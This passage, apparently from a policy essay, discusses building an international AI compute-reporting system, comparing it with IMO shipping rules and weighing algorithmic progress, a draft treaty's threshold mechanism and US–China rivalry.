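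AI also has no equivalent of the IMO, which already had decades of experience with ships and working relations with nearly every government involved. The AI safety institutes are much newer, and China is not a member of the OECD. A new body would need time to hire staff and earn trust, but the small number of developers would keep its workload manageable. It could start as a shared secretariat with a secure database and perhaps a few dozen staff. It would not need inspectors until governments wanted it to check figures itself.

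Shipping has no good parallel to the changing relation between compute and capability. A tonne of fuel produces about the same amount of CO2 every year, but Scher and colleagues cite research in which the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single discovery can reduce it even more, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone did so by a factor of 7.2. At the IMO, a substantial rule change must circulate for six months before adoption and may take another 16 months to enter into force. Over those 22 months, the compute needed for the same capability would fall by a factor of about 7.5 at the yearly rate they cite, so a limit could be badly out of date before it took effect.

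The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately if there is a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This is fast enough, but either country could veto tighter limits that would hurt its own companies.

Algorithmic progress undermines compute reporting less than it undermines compute limits. A record of a 3×10^25 FLOP run in 2027 will still be accurate in 2032, even if a much smaller run could by then produce an equally capable model. Belfield accepts that his whole proposal would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or developers could train across many scattered sites. A register with separate entries for training stages, sites and chip-hours would give governments some warning of both changes.

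Rivalry between the United States and China is the hardest obstacle to joining national reports into an international system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A country would not lose its lead in this way by requiring reports, so it can begin without waiting for its rival. The EU could collect figures from American and Chinese developers that sell models in Europe without either government's agreement. But China ordered its airlines to stay out of the EU's carbon market, and the United States demanded an exemption from European methane rules, so either government might tell its developers not to answer. Both would have most reason to object to questions about the location and capacity of data centres. The EU would have a better chance of getting answers if it first asked only for the compute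 totals of models already on sale in Europe. It could ask for the rest once it had shown that it could keep those totals secret.
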